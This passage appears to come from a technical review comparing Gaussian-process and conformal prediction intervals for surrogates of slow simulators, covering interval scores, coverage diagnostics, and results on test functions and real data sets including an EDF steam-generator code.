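1.0 + 20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 2.2

1.5 + 20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.0

and the wider intervals are better. If instead the narrow intervals miss 12% of the time by 0.2, and the wide ones 5% of the time by 0.25, the scores are

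1.0 + 20 × 0.12 × 0.20 = 1.48

1.5 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.75

Now the narrower intervals score better, even though their coverage is slightly below 90%. If the engineer had asked for 99% intervals, the multiplier would be 200, and the wider intervals would again score better, with 4.0 against 5.8 for the narrower ones.

The factor 2/α makes the correct interval the best one to report. Raising the upper end by a small amount ε adds ε to the width and reduces the penalty by 2ε/α whenever the output lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the output lies above the upper end with probability α/2, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end.

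The average scores for the four sets of intervals in the table are 7.1 for those that are too narrow, 6.8 for those that are too wide, 7.0 for the constant margin and 5.5 for those that are right in both regions. The scores of the last two differ even though they have the same overall coverage and almost the same average width. In the constant-function example, the absurd surrogate scores 4.1, while one that returned c with a zero-width interval would score 0.

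The score has the units of the output, so it can rank methods on one code but not across codes. It's also noisy, because a few large misses can dominate the average. At the 90% level, one miss by 0.5 among 20 test runs adds 0.5 to the average. Infinite intervals make the average infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes it over the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. A reader needs both figures because a method could improve its average by returning infinite intervals at the hardest inputs.

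To score a whole predicted distribution, Pion and Vazquez (2025) use a scaled continuous ranked probability score. The unscaled score is the average distance between the true output and a random draw from the prediction, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Scaling by the average distance between draws makes scores easier to compare between predictions with very different spreads.

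### Where the misses fall

An average score ranks methods, but it doesn't show where the misses are. To find them, the engineer can group the test runs by region, such as the edges of the design, or by interval width, and compute the coverage in each group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes both groupings and uses the lowest group coverage as the measure. Grouping by width doesn't require any prior idea of where the code is difficult, but it doesn't help with a constant margin, because every test run falls in the same group.

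Measuring coverage by group takes many test runs. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds in each group to measure coverage to within about a percentage point. The lowest measured coverage among several groups also tends to be below the true value. If an engineer splits 300 test runs into ten groups of 30, and the true coverage is 90% in every group, the lowest measured coverage will be 80% or less about half the time.

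Worst-slab coverage searches for the region with the lowest coverage instead of fixing the groups in advance. It searches among slabs that hold at least a given share of the test runs, where a slab is the set of inputs between two parallel planes. Because the search can find a slab whose measured coverage is low only by chance, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) distinguishes a biased version, which uses the same data to choose the slab and measure its coverage, from an unbiased version, which measures coverage on separate data.

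*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to predict from the input how likely the interval is to contain the output. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%. If a classifier does better on test points it was not trained on, that is evidence of uneven coverage. For the constant margin in the table, always predicting 90% gives a mean squared error of 0.09, and a classifier that predicts the actual coverage in each region gives 0.0675. The difference, 0.0225, is the average squared gap between the regional coverage and 90%.

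A weak classifier finds only part of the gap, so a value near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even across inputs. For a deterministic code and a fixed surrogate, the interval at any single input either contains the output or misses it, so the result depends on how finely the classifier can divide the input space. The classifier also has little to learn from, because 100 test runs of good 90% intervals include only about ten misses.

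Rank correlation can be used to check whether wider intervals go with larger errors, without dividing the test runs into groups. The engineer ranks the runs by interval width and again by absolute error, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that the ranks are uncorrelated. Jaber and colleagues use this correlation to measure adaptivity.

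Even ideal intervals can have only a modest rank correlation between width and absolute error. If a GP's posterior standard deviation is 0.2 at three quarters of the inputs and 0.6 at the rest, the correlation is about 0.44 even when the model is exactly right, because many errors at uncertain inputs are small by chance. If the standard deviation is the same everywhere, the correlation should be about zero. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) simulated data with constant noise and got 0.008 for the true distribution. They advise against using this measure.

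Rank correlation also ignores scale, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes, so intervals ten times too wide score the same as correct ones. Normalising with β = 2 instead of β = 1 leaves the order of the widths unchanged, so rank correlation doesn't detect the uneven coverage this caused in the earlier example. To check size as well as order, the same paper sorts the test points into 15 bins by predicted variance and compares the average predicted variance with the mean squared error in each bin.

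### Why leave-one-out coverage can mislead

Coverage can be estimated without separate test runs by leaving out each run in the design in turn and checking whether its interval contains the output. Pion and Vazquez (2025) warn that reusing the data this way introduces biases.

Leave-one-out coverage can be a circular check on a conformal interval. With 19 runs at the 90% level, 18 of the 19 leave-one-out errors fall within the jackknife's margin by construction, however bad the surrogate is. A GP has a milder form of the problem because maximum likelihood fits its hyperparameters to the same runs. If the analyst tuned them to reach 90% leave-one-out coverage, that coverage shows only that the tuning worked.

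Leave-one-out errors also depend on where the runs are. On an evenly spaced design, they overstate the errors between the runs, as in the earlier jackknife example. If an optimiser has concentrated the runs in one corner, most of the leave-one-out errors describe that corner. The n results aren't independent either, so the standard error formula doesn't strictly apply. Leave-one-out coverage is still useful for detecting poor calibration. A GP whose 90% intervals contain only 30 of 50 left-out outputs is almost certainly overconfident, but 45 of 50 is weak evidence that it is calibrated.

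Repeated splitting has a similar limit. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests dividing the held-out data at random into calibration and test sets many times and checking that the average coverage is about 90%. By the rank argument, this average is k/(n + 1) for any surrogate, apart from random variation and ties. The check is good for finding programming errors, its stated purpose, but it can't distinguish good intervals from bad ones.

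### Why accuracy does not certify intervals

Engineers often validate a surrogate with the predictivity coefficient,

Q² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the output)

A Q² of 0.99 means that the typical error is a tenth of the output's standard deviation. The formula for Q² does not include the posterior standard deviation, so multiplying every interval's width by ten would leave Q² unchanged.

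Jaber and colleagues built GP surrogates of the nuclear code with three Matérn kernels. With the smoothest kernel, the GP had a Q² of 0.997, but its 90% intervals covered 85% of the test outputs. With the roughest, Q² was 0.990 and coverage was 96%. Both coverages differ from 90% by more than two standard errors for a test of 200 runs, so the intervals were too narrow for the more accurate surrogate and too wide for the less accurate one.

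The more accurate surrogate is still the better starting point. Its intervals were 1.6 wide on average, compared with 4.7 for the other surrogate. If the errors were normal, widening its intervals by 14% and narrowing the other's by 20% would bring both to 90% coverage, with average widths of about 1.9 and 3.8.

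## Experiments on functions whose answer is known

A test function is a formula that stands in for a slow code. Researchers evaluate it at a few dozen inputs, fit a surrogate, compute the intervals, and then evaluate the formula at thousands of other inputs to see which intervals contain the true value. With 4,000 test inputs, the standard error of a measured coverage near 90% is about half a percentage point, compared with almost 7 points for the 20 test runs that might be feasible with a slow code. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with a hundred new designs to estimate both the average coverage, which is what conformal methods guarantee, and how much coverage varies between designs.

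The share of test functions on which a GP is overconfident is a poor guide to how often it will be overconfident on real simulators. Most standard test functions are smooth everywhere and have ten inputs or fewer, and none involves a solver that sometimes stops at the wrong answer. Researchers also choose which functions to test, often because they are hard. These experiments are more useful for checking whether a method behaves as its theory predicts, and for measuring how badly it fails when the theory's assumptions don't hold.

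### How far off a GP's own intervals can be

A computer can draw a function from a GP, so researchers can test a GP on data that meet its assumptions and then break one assumption at a time. Burnaev and Nazarov did this in 2016 with two inputs and 1,500 random runs, and repeated the test on a function called f2, which is not a draw from a GP. They gave the outputs a noise-to-signal ratio of one in a million or one in ten, and set the model's assumed ratio to either value. They tried four kernel settings, three with fixed length-scales and one chosen by maximum likelihood.

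The table's fourth column gives the range of the GP's miss rates over the four kernel settings when the nominal miss rate is 5%. The last two columns give the largest gap, in percentage points, between nominal and measured miss rates across four nominal rates (1%, 5%, 10% and 25%), all the kernel settings and, for conformal prediction, four versions of the full conformal method.

| Function | True noise ratio | Assumed noise ratio | GP miss rate, nominal 5% | Largest gap, GP | Largest gap, conformal |
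|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP draw | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1.2% to 5.3% | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| GP draw | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.5% to 4.2% | 22.7 | 2.6 |
| GP draw | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 4.9% to 13.1% | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| GP draw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.7% to 4.9% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| f2 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.6% to 4.4% | 22.4 | 3.0 |
| f2 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.1% to 3.0% | 23.8 | 3.2 |
| f2 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 3.9% to 28.6% | 25.0 | 2.0 |
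| f2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9% to 5.9% | 8.6 | 0.6 |

The GP's high miss rates, 13.1% and 28.6%, both come from a model that assumes almost exact outputs when the outputs are noisy. That mistake cannot happen with a deterministic code, because its outputs have no noise. The rows with almost no true noise are closer to a surrogate's situation, and there the GP's intervals were mostly too wide. For one kernel setting, intervals that should have missed 25% of the GP draw's test points missed only 4.7%.

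The conformal gaps never exceeded 3.2 points, whichever kernel or noise level the model assumed, and were largest for nearly exact outputs. The published figures don't give the direction of these gaps, but in similar tests with one input the conformal intervals covered more than their nominal level. Burnaev and Nazarov also used a step function of one input, with designs of 25 to 1,600 runs. Conformal coverage approached the nominal level as the design grew, but GP coverage did not consistently do so. The main reservation about all these results is the design size, because hardly anyone with a slow code has 1,500 runs.

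Pion and Vazquez (2025) used designs of a more familiar size, 20 runs per input. They took six standard functions with two to six inputs, drew 100 random designs for each and checked the intervals at 4,000 test inputs. They fitted the GP by maximum likelihood, using a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν = 2.5. Its 90% intervals covered 85% of the outputs of the Goldstein-Price function and 100% of the outputs of the Branin function. Both functions are smooth formulas with two inputs, and both were fitted with 40 runs and the same kernel, so a user could not have told from the set-up which way the intervals would err.

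A much worse failure appears in MAPIE's *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Gaussian Process Surrogates, Jaber et al. (2025)*, a documentation page for a Python conformal prediction library. It reproduces an experiment by Jaber and colleagues on a function of one input between −10 and 10. The function equals −x below 1 and sin x from 1 upwards, so it jumps at 1. The script picks ten of 100 evenly spaced inputs at random as the design and tests on the other 90. The GP's 90% intervals contained the true output at 30 of the 90 test points (33.3%). The plain jackknife+ reached 90.0% coverage, and J+GP, which divides each error by the GP's posterior standard deviation, reached 95.6%.

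The jump is at a single input, so it can't by itself explain misses at two thirds of the inputs. Ten runs also give only about three per wave of the sine, and the kernel uses one fitted length-scale for both the straight and wavy parts. Having too few runs and a badly chosen kernel probably did as much damage as the jump.

The two conformal results differ by only five test points on one random design, which means very little. With ten runs at the 90% level, the jackknife+ has to use the most extreme of its ten lower ends and of its ten upper ends. For comparison, the coverage of a split conformal interval with ten calibration scores has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. MAPIE also prints no widths, so the example shows that a GP can fail badly on ten runs but not how wide the repaired intervals are.

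### What calibration does to the width

Pion and Vazquez (2024) reported both interval widths and calibration. They used six functions with two, four or six inputs, 20 runs per input, 1,100 test inputs and 40 random designs per function. They varied the smoothness of the Matérn kernel to see how the methods perform when it is poorly chosen. The table gives some of their results. The widths are averages for 90% intervals, and the IAE is the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all levels.

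| Function | Kernel smoothness ν | GP width | J+GP width | GP IAE | J+GP IAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park (4 inputs) | 1.5 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Park | 9.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Branin (2 inputs) | 1.5 | 14 | 8.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Branin | 5.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Branin | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Goldstein-Price (2 inputs) | 1.5 | 64,000 | 70,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
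| Goldstein-Price | 9.5 | 29,000 | 45,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Becker (2 inputs) | 9.5 | 0.0064 | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Hartmann6 (6 inputs) | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Calibration narrowed some of the GP's intervals and widened others. On the Park function with the roughest kernel, J+GP halved the width of the intervals and cut the IAE from 0.25 to 0.04. On the Becker function with the smoothest kernel, it doubled the width and cut the IAE by more than half.

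In a few cases, conformal prediction did not improve the IAE. On Branin with the smoothest kernel, all three conformal methods made the intervals about a fifth wider and raised the IAE from 0.08 to 0.09, a small difference that could easily be chance over 40 designs. On Park with the same kernel, the IAE was 0.08 for every method. Pion and Vazquez write that all the conformal methods improve the IAE, which is true of most of their results but not of these. A user who starts from a reasonably calibrated GP shouldn't expect much improvement.

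On the Goldstein-Price function with the roughest kernel, J+GP changed the 90% width by only 9%, yet the IAE fell from 0.19 to 0.06. The GP's 90% intervals must have been roughly the right size, so most of its miscalibration lay at other levels, as one would expect if the errors had heavy tails. Goldstein-Price outputs run from 3 to about a million, and most of the surface is low, so a surrogate makes many small errors and a few very large ones. A normal distribution wide enough to cover 90% of such errors gives intervals that are much too wide at lower levels.

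Even a perfectly valid method has some IAE, because its coverage varies from design to design. For split conformal prediction, this variation follows a Beta distribution. Including the noise from 1,100 test inputs, the expected IAE is about 0.05 with 40 calibration scores, 0.035 with 80 and 0.03 with 120. With the roughest kernel, J+GP had an IAE of 0.06 on all three functions with 40 runs, 0.04 on both functions with 80 and 0.03 on Hartmann6 with 120. The jackknife+ doesn't follow the Beta distribution exactly, but the match suggests that almost all the remaining error came from variation between designs, which no recalibration on the same runs can remove. With the smoothest kernel, the IAE on the functions with 40 runs was between 0.08 and 0.11, and this variation doesn't explain all of it.

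The choice of kernel affected interval width far more than the choice between a GP and a conformal interval. On Park, the J+GP intervals were 24 times as wide with the roughest kernel as with the smoothest, and on Branin they were 17 times as wide at ν = 1.5 as at ν = 5.5. The rougher kernel had the lower IAE on both functions, but nobody would prefer it, because its well-calibrated intervals were around poor predictions.

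Test functions are least representative when it comes to the smoothness of the kernel. Their formulas are smooth, so a very smooth kernel suits them, but it might do worse on a computer code with even a little numerical jitter. Still, the kernel made little difference on the two Hartmann functions. On the four-input version, the J+GP widths were 0.90 and 0.83 at the two extremes of smoothness.

The 2025 experiments confirm that GP intervals can need opposite corrections on the same function. On Branin with ν = 2.5, J+GP roughly halved the width of the GP's 90% intervals and lowered their coverage from 100% to 90%. In the earlier study, with ν = 9.5, it widened them. Whether a GP's intervals are too narrow or too wide therefore depends on both the function and the kernel, so a user can't look it up in advance.

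### A parametric rival

Conformal intervals are jagged functions of the data and become infinite when runs are scarce. The generalised normal method of Pion and Vazquez (2025), introduced earlier as a repair inside the GP framework, avoids both drawbacks. They call it BCR-GP, short for Bayesian-calibrated residuals for Gaussian processes. The density it assumes for the errors is proportional to

exp(−(|r| / c)^b)

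Here r is the error divided by σ(x), c sets the spread and b sets the shape. The standard normal distribution has b = 2 and c = √2, and the Laplace distribution has b = 1. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the leave-one-out error at each run and divide it by the leave-one-out standard deviation.
2. Treat these n numbers as a sample from a generalised normal distribution. Starting from flat priors between 0 and 10 for both b and c, draw several thousand plausible pairs (b, c) from the posterior.
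3. Choose one pair.
4. At any input x, report m(x) ± q·σ(x), where q comes from the chosen distribution.

If the chosen pair is b = 1 and c = 1, the multiplier q is 0.69 for a 50% interval, 2.30 for 90% and 4.61 for 99%, compared with 0.67, 1.64 and 2.58 for the normal distribution. The 50% interval hardly changes, while the 99% interval becomes almost 80% wider. Rescaling σ(x) by a single factor can't produce both changes.

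For the third step, Pion and Vazquez offer two rules. The cautious rule ranks the plausible pairs by the variance they imply and picks one near the top. With a tolerance of 0.1, 10% of the plausible pairs imply a larger variance, and with 0.01, 1% do. The calibration rule compares the distribution functions of the plausible pairs and picks the pair whose function stays closest to nearly all the others.

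The table shows the percentage of test outputs inside the nominal 90% intervals, averaged over the 100 designs.

| Function (inputs) | GP | J+GP | BCR-GP, tolerance 0.01 | BCR-GP, tolerance 0.1 | BCR-GP, calibration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein-Price (2) | 85 | 87 | 92 | 89 | 86 |
| Ackley (4) | 90 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
| Hartmann3 (3) | 93 | 89 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
| Dixon-Price (4) | 87 | 88 | 93 | 90 | 87 |
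| Rosenbrock (6) | 85 | 87 | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| Branin (2) | 100 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 91 |

The GP's coverage differed from the nominal level by 4.3 points on average, J+GP's by 1.8 and that of BCR-GP with a tolerance of 0.1 by 1.7. J+GP tended to cover slightly too little and BCR-GP slightly too much. On Ackley, the GP's coverage was exactly at the nominal level and J+GP's was 2 points below it. The coverage of the full conformal GP and CPS-GP, the conformal method that returns a whole distribution, was within a point of J+GP's on every function.

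The comparison slightly favored BCR-GP, because Pion and Vazquez chose a tolerance of about 0.1 after examining its effect on Goldstein-Price and Dixon-Price, two of the six test functions. On both, BCR-GP's coverage was 2 points closer to 90% than J+GP's. On the other four, BCR-GP was closer only on Rosenbrock, and it was off by 2.25 points on average, against 1.5 for J+GP. These differences are small, and choosing between the methods on coverage at 90% alone would be hard to justify.

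At 95%, the calibration rule did worse. On Goldstein-Price its intervals covered only 90%, against 93% for the cautious rule with a tolerance of 0.1. The calibration rule minimises the largest gap between two distribution functions, so it is not very sensitive to errors in the tails, where all distribution functions are close to 0 or 1. The cautious rule seems the better default for a user who mostly needs 90% or 95% intervals.

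The published widths don't help to decide this. On Branin, Pion and Vazquez list the BCR-GP intervals (tolerance 0.1) as 1.81 times as wide as the GP's, but with 94% coverage against the GP's 100%. Both intervals are centred on the same prediction and proportional to the same σ(x), so for any one design the wider one contains the narrower one and can't cover less. The J+GP widths are consistent with the coverage. Its intervals were 23% wider than the GP's on Goldstein-Price, where coverage was higher, and 13% narrower on Hartmann3, where it was lower.

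BCR-GP was better calibrated over all levels, measured by the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform one. On Branin this gap was 0.24 for the GP, 0.14 for CPS-GP and 0.11 for BCR-GP with the calibration rule. A conformal distribution built from 40 errors would have an average gap of about 0.14 from chance alone, so CPS-GP probably did as well as it could. BCR-GP can do better because it estimates only two numbers from those errors, which averages out some of the chance variation. However, it has to assume a shape for the distribution, and that shape is symmetric, so it can't represent a surrogate whose errors are mostly in one direction.

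Recalibration didn't always help, even by this measure. On Dixon-Price, the GP's own gap of 0.07 was smaller than that of any recalibrated version. The scaled continuous ranked probability score, which also rewards sharp predictions, improved from 0.49 to 0.30 on Branin but by no more than 0.03 on the other five functions. Where the GP was already roughly right, recalibration made almost no difference to the overall quality of the predictions.

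The stronger argument for BCR-GP is its performance on small designs. With five runs per input, the 95% intervals from CPS-GP were infinite, while BCR-GP with a tolerance of 0.01 gave finite intervals with coverage slightly above 95%. On Hartmann6, the coverage of that version of BCR-GP was close to the nominal levels, while CPS-GP and the plain GP were both noticeably off. But BCR-GP has no guarantee. It depends on the generalised normal shape being adequate and on leave-one-out errors resembling future errors, and so far Pion and Vazquez have checked these assumptions only by experiment.

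### Surrogates with no variance of their own

A polynomial chaos expansion gives a prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty, so users often estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They resample the runs with replacement, refit the expansion many times, and use the range containing most of the refitted predictions as the interval. In January 2026 Hatstatt and colleagues compared such intervals with conformal ones on the Ishigami function, which combines the sines of two inputs with the fourth power of a third, and the borehole function, which gives the flow of water through a drilled hole from eight inputs. They deliberately kept the expansions simple. With 200 runs, the mean squared error was about 20% of the output's variance for Ishigami and 0.1% for the borehole.

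Because the function has a known formula, they could also calibrate a split conformal interval on a million extra runs and use it as a reference. The full conformal and jackknife+ intervals were about as wide as this reference and had the right average coverage. The bootstrap intervals were narrower, and their coverage was clearly too low. This is probably because the bootstrap measures only how much the fit changes with the choice of runs. An expansion of degree 5 can't follow the Ishigami function whichever runs are chosen, so all the refitted expansions share an error that the bootstrap doesn't measure.

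With 40 runs and sparse expansions, the bootstrap's coverage was almost complete for some designs and very poor for others. The conformal methods stayed near their target coverage when the terms were selected afresh for each fit. For full conformal prediction, Hatstatt and colleagues used a shortcut that fixes the strength of the penalty on extra terms in advance. This gives up the strict coverage guarantee, though the measured coverage stayed close to nominal. Computing 1,000 intervals on a laptop took 5.6 to 6.7 seconds with the shortcut and about one second or less with the jackknife+, both negligible compared with one run of a slow code.

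Besides coverage, they measured the rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, to check whether the intervals were wider where the errors were larger. For the jackknife+ the correlation was about zero, sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative, because its intervals had almost the same width everywhere. For full conformal prediction it was positive in all 100 repetitions, which fits the earlier finding that ranking in-sample errors widens the intervals at influential inputs. The bootstrap had the highest correlation, especially for the full expansions.

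The method with the worst coverage was also the best at showing where the surrogate errs. Dividing each conformal error by the local bootstrap spread, much as J+GP divides by the GP's standard deviation, might combine this strength with better coverage, but Hatstatt and colleagues did not test this.

In *Conformalized Polynomial Chaos Expansion for Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Modeling* (2025), Loukrezis and Giovanis tested the jackknife and jackknife+ on four other formulas, with one, six, seven and ten inputs. They used random designs, 100 repetitions, 10,000 test inputs and a 95% coverage target. For the three functions with several inputs, the designs had between 2 and 10 runs per polynomial term. Average coverage was usually near the target and more often above it than below. Coverage varied a great deal between small designs, and both this variation and the interval widths shrank as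 runs were added. The plain jackknife gave wider intervals than the jackknife+ on small designs and nearly identical ones on large designs.

Loukrezis and Giovanis also tried normalised scores and found no consistent benefit. They divided every error by the standard deviation of the output over the whole input space and multiplied by it again at the end, so in principle the two steps cancel. Normalising can make the intervals wider in some places than in others only if the divisor changes with x, as it does for GPs. Their result is therefore not evidence for or against that kind of normalising.

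### Why the jackknife+ ends up on different sides of its target

Jackknife+ coverage was about on target or slightly above it with polynomial expansions, and up to 3 points below it with GPs. The likeliest explanation is that the studies differed in what they fitted in advance. An expansion with fixed terms has only coefficients to estimate, and the leave-one-out formulas re-estimate these without the omitted run. Pion and Vazquez chose the GP's length-scales from all the runs and kept them, so each omitted run had already influenced its own prediction. When Hatstatt and colleagues chose the terms of sparse expansions once from all the runs, jackknife+ coverage also fell below the target, which supports this explanation.

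The same difference helps explain why two papers reached different conclusions about the kernel. Burnaev and Nazarov concluded that conformal coverage barely depends on it, whereas Pion and Vazquez (2024) found that the IAE of J+GP on the Becker function rose from 0.06 to 0.11 as the kernel became smoother. Burnaev and Nazarov had 1,500 runs and fixed most of their kernels beforehand, which preserves the guarantee, while Pion and Vazquez had 40 runs and tuned the kernel on them.

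It would take little computation to test directly whether reusing the runs lowers J+GP's coverage. Someone could rerun the 2025 comparison and re-estimate the length-scales each time a run is left out, as the MAPIE example script does. If J+GP then covered 90% on Goldstein-Price and Rosenbrock instead of 87%, the reuse would account for the whole shortfall.

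## Studies on real data and working simulators

Measurements and industrial codes have irregularities that nobody designed, so studies on them show which modelling errors occur in practice. However, the supply of cases is fixed. A researcher with data on 209 computers can't generate 4,000 more cases, as they could with a formula, so the measured coverage is often too imprecise to rank two methods, especially at the 99% level. Most of these studies also split their data at random, so the test cases come from the same distribution as the rest and exchangeability holds almost by construction.

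### Four public data sets

Papadopoulos compared ordinary GP intervals with his full conformal version on four data sets from a public repository. The data sets cover house prices in 506 areas of Boston, the fuel consumption of 392 car models, the performance of 209 computer processors and the response time of a servo mechanism in 167 settings. None comes from a deterministic code, so the GP included a noise term. He ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times. Both methods used the same hyperparameters, fitted by maximum likelihood. The table gives his results for the squared-exponential kernel and for scores divided by the GP's standard deviation.

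| Data set | Nominal level | GP width | Conformal width | GP misses | Conformal misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston houses | 90% | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Boston houses | 99% | 14.5 | 19.8 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Cars | 90% | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| Cars | 99% | 13.0 | 19.3 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Processors | 90% | 109 | 110 | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Processors | 99% | 170 | 253 | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Servo | 90% | 1.85 | 1.65 | 9.0% | 10.2% |
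| Servo | 99% | 2.90 | 6.70 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

For houses and cars, the GP's 90% intervals were slightly too wide and its 99% intervals much too narrow. Conformal calibration narrowed the 90% intervals by 7% to 10% and widened the 99% intervals by 37% to 48%. At 95% the two methods gave nearly the same results, with widths of about 11 and miss rates of about 5% for the houses. No single multiplier could have corrected the GP's intervals at all three levels, so the shape of its error distribution must have been wrong.

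The ratio of the 99% interval's width to the 90% interval's width shows how far the errors were from normal. It is 1.57 for normal errors and 2 for Laplace errors. For the conformal intervals, it was 2.4 for houses, 2.5 for cars, 2.3 for processors and 4.1 for the servo. The servo ratio rests on very little evidence because, with 150 training cases, the 99% margin depends on the single largest normalised error, which one odd setting can determine. The servo intervals missed 0.7% of cases instead of 1% because a new error exceeds the largest of 150 with probability 1/151.

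Papadopoulos also ran a simulation that suggests where such errors come from. He drew functions from a GP and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, except that each observation had a 10% chance of noise ten times as large. A GP fitted to these data missed 8.5%, 5.2% and 2.6% of test cases at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, compared with 8.5%, 5.3% and 2.7% for the car data. A small group of badly predicted cases is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though the match doesn't prove that a tenth of the car records are outliers.

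Changing the kernel didn't help. Across the five kernels tested, the GP's 99% intervals missed between 2.6% and 2.9% of houses and cars, and between 3.8% and 5.6% of processors and servo settings. The GP assumes normal errors whichever of these kernels it uses, and that assumption failed.

He also tested four methods that recalibrate a GP on held-out data, giving each a quarter of the training cases. The 99% intervals from three of them still missed between 1.7% and 3.8% of cases. The fourth, a split conformal method with signed errors, kept its guarantee but returned infinite 99% intervals on all four data sets, because it needs 199 calibration cases for a finite interval at that level and even the Boston data supplied only about 114. On the servo data, its 90% intervals were more than twice as wide as those of full conformal prediction. These results support the advice to avoid splitting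 small data sets.

Dividing the errors by the GP's standard deviation mattered most for the processor data, where it cut the average width of the 99% intervals from 537 to 253. For the car data it made almost no difference (19.7 against 19.3), presumably because the GP was about equally uncertain about most of the cars.

### The same processors, a different verdict

Jaber and colleagues also used the processor data in their 2024 study, training on 167 processors and testing on the other 42. The table gives their results for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5.

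| Intervals | Width at 90% | Width at 95% | Width at 99% | Covered at 90% | Covered at 95% | Covered at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 73 | 87 | 114 | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| Jackknife+ | 30 | 52 | 279 | 40 of 42 | 40 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| J+GP | 30 | 42 | 152 | 40 of 42 | 40 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

At the 90% level, the J+GP intervals were less than half as wide as the GP intervals and covered more than 90% of the test processors. With the roughest kernel, they were 28% as wide but covered 88%. At the 99% level, the GP intervals were narrower. The plain jackknife+ intervals were about 2.4 times as wide as the GP intervals and covered no more processors.

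The test set is too small to show that the extra width at 99% was wasted. With 42 test points, the measured coverage can be 100% or 97.6%, with nothing in between. Intervals with a true coverage of 99% would miss at least one of the 42 processors about a third of the time, while intervals with a true coverage of 95% would miss at most one about 37% of the time. A result of 41 out of 42 is compatible with any true coverage from about 87% to 99.9%.

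Jaber and colleagues count a method as reaching the 99% level only if its measured coverage is at least 98.6%. On this test set, that requires covering every processor. Each of the 27 combinations of method, kernel and exponent missed exactly one, almost certainly the same one, so none reached the 99% level.

Judging from their other figures, the surrogate's error on that processor was probably around 550, too large for any interval of useful width to contain. Its mean squared error was about 7,700, so the squared errors for the 42 processors add up to about 323,000. Forty of the processors lay inside jackknife+ intervals only 30 wide on average, so their errors were mostly below 15 and contributed at most about 9,000 to the total. One more lay inside the 99% interval, with an error of at most about 140, which leaves most of the total to the remaining processor. This estimate assumes that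 the jackknife+ margin was nearly constant, as it usually is.

The jackknife+ interval was so wide because, with 167 training cases, the 99% margin is the largest leave-one-out error, and the training set evidently contained outliers too. The J+GP interval was only about half as wide, presumably because the worst-predicted processors were unusual machines for which the GP's standard deviation was already large.

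The two studies disagree about the GP's 90% intervals. Papadopoulos found that they missed about 12% of processors, while Jaber and colleagues found that narrower ones missed only 2%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since a method with a 12% miss rate would miss at most one of 42 processors only about 3% of the time. A likelier cause is the noise level, which Papadopoulos fitted by maximum likelihood and Jaber and colleagues set by hand. A GP can therefore look too cautious or overconfident on the same data, depending on how an analyst fits it. The cross-validation results deserve more weight because every processor served as a test case.

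### A code for clogged steam generators

Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Approach to Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation with Marginal Coverage Guarantees*, the journal version of the same work, applied the methods to the steam-generator code developed by the French electricity company EDF. The code uses seven uncertain inputs to predict how far clogging has progressed at a given time. Clogging strains the tubes and changes how the generators would respond in an accident. The study used 1,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, 800 for training and 200 for testing, so the design meets the conformal assumption. However, many slow codes allow far fewer than 800 runs.

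The predictivity coefficient Q² was at least 0.99 for all three Matérn kernels, so it barely distinguished them. The table shows the results for the smoothest kernel (ν = 2.5). The last column gives the rank correlation between the width of the 90% intervals and the absolute error.

| Intervals | Covered at 90% | Covered at 95% | Covered at 99% | Width at 90% | Width at 95% | Width at 99% | Width–error correlation |
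|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 85% | 88.5% | 94.5% | 1.63 | 1.94 | 2.56 | 0.28 |
| Jackknife+ | 84% | 92% | 96.5% | 1.35 | 1.84 | 3.11 | −0.05 |
| J+GP | 84.5% | 90.5% | 97% | 1.51 | 2.07 | 3.69 | 0.28 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 90.5% | 95% | 98% | 1.76 | 2.23 | 3.51 | 0.61 |
| J-minmax-GP | 89.5% | 96% | 99.5% | 1.92 | 2.48 | 4.08 | 0.42 |

The GP's intervals covered too little at every level, most seriously at 99%, where they missed 11 of 200 test runs instead of the expected two. J-minmax-GP came close to the nominal level each time, with intervals 18% wider than the GP's at 90% and 60% wider at 99%. In the 2024 version, Jaber and colleagues also tried dividing by the square root of the GP's standard deviation. This gave coverage of 91%, 95.5% and 98.5% with intervals only 6%, 12% and 37% wider than the GP's.

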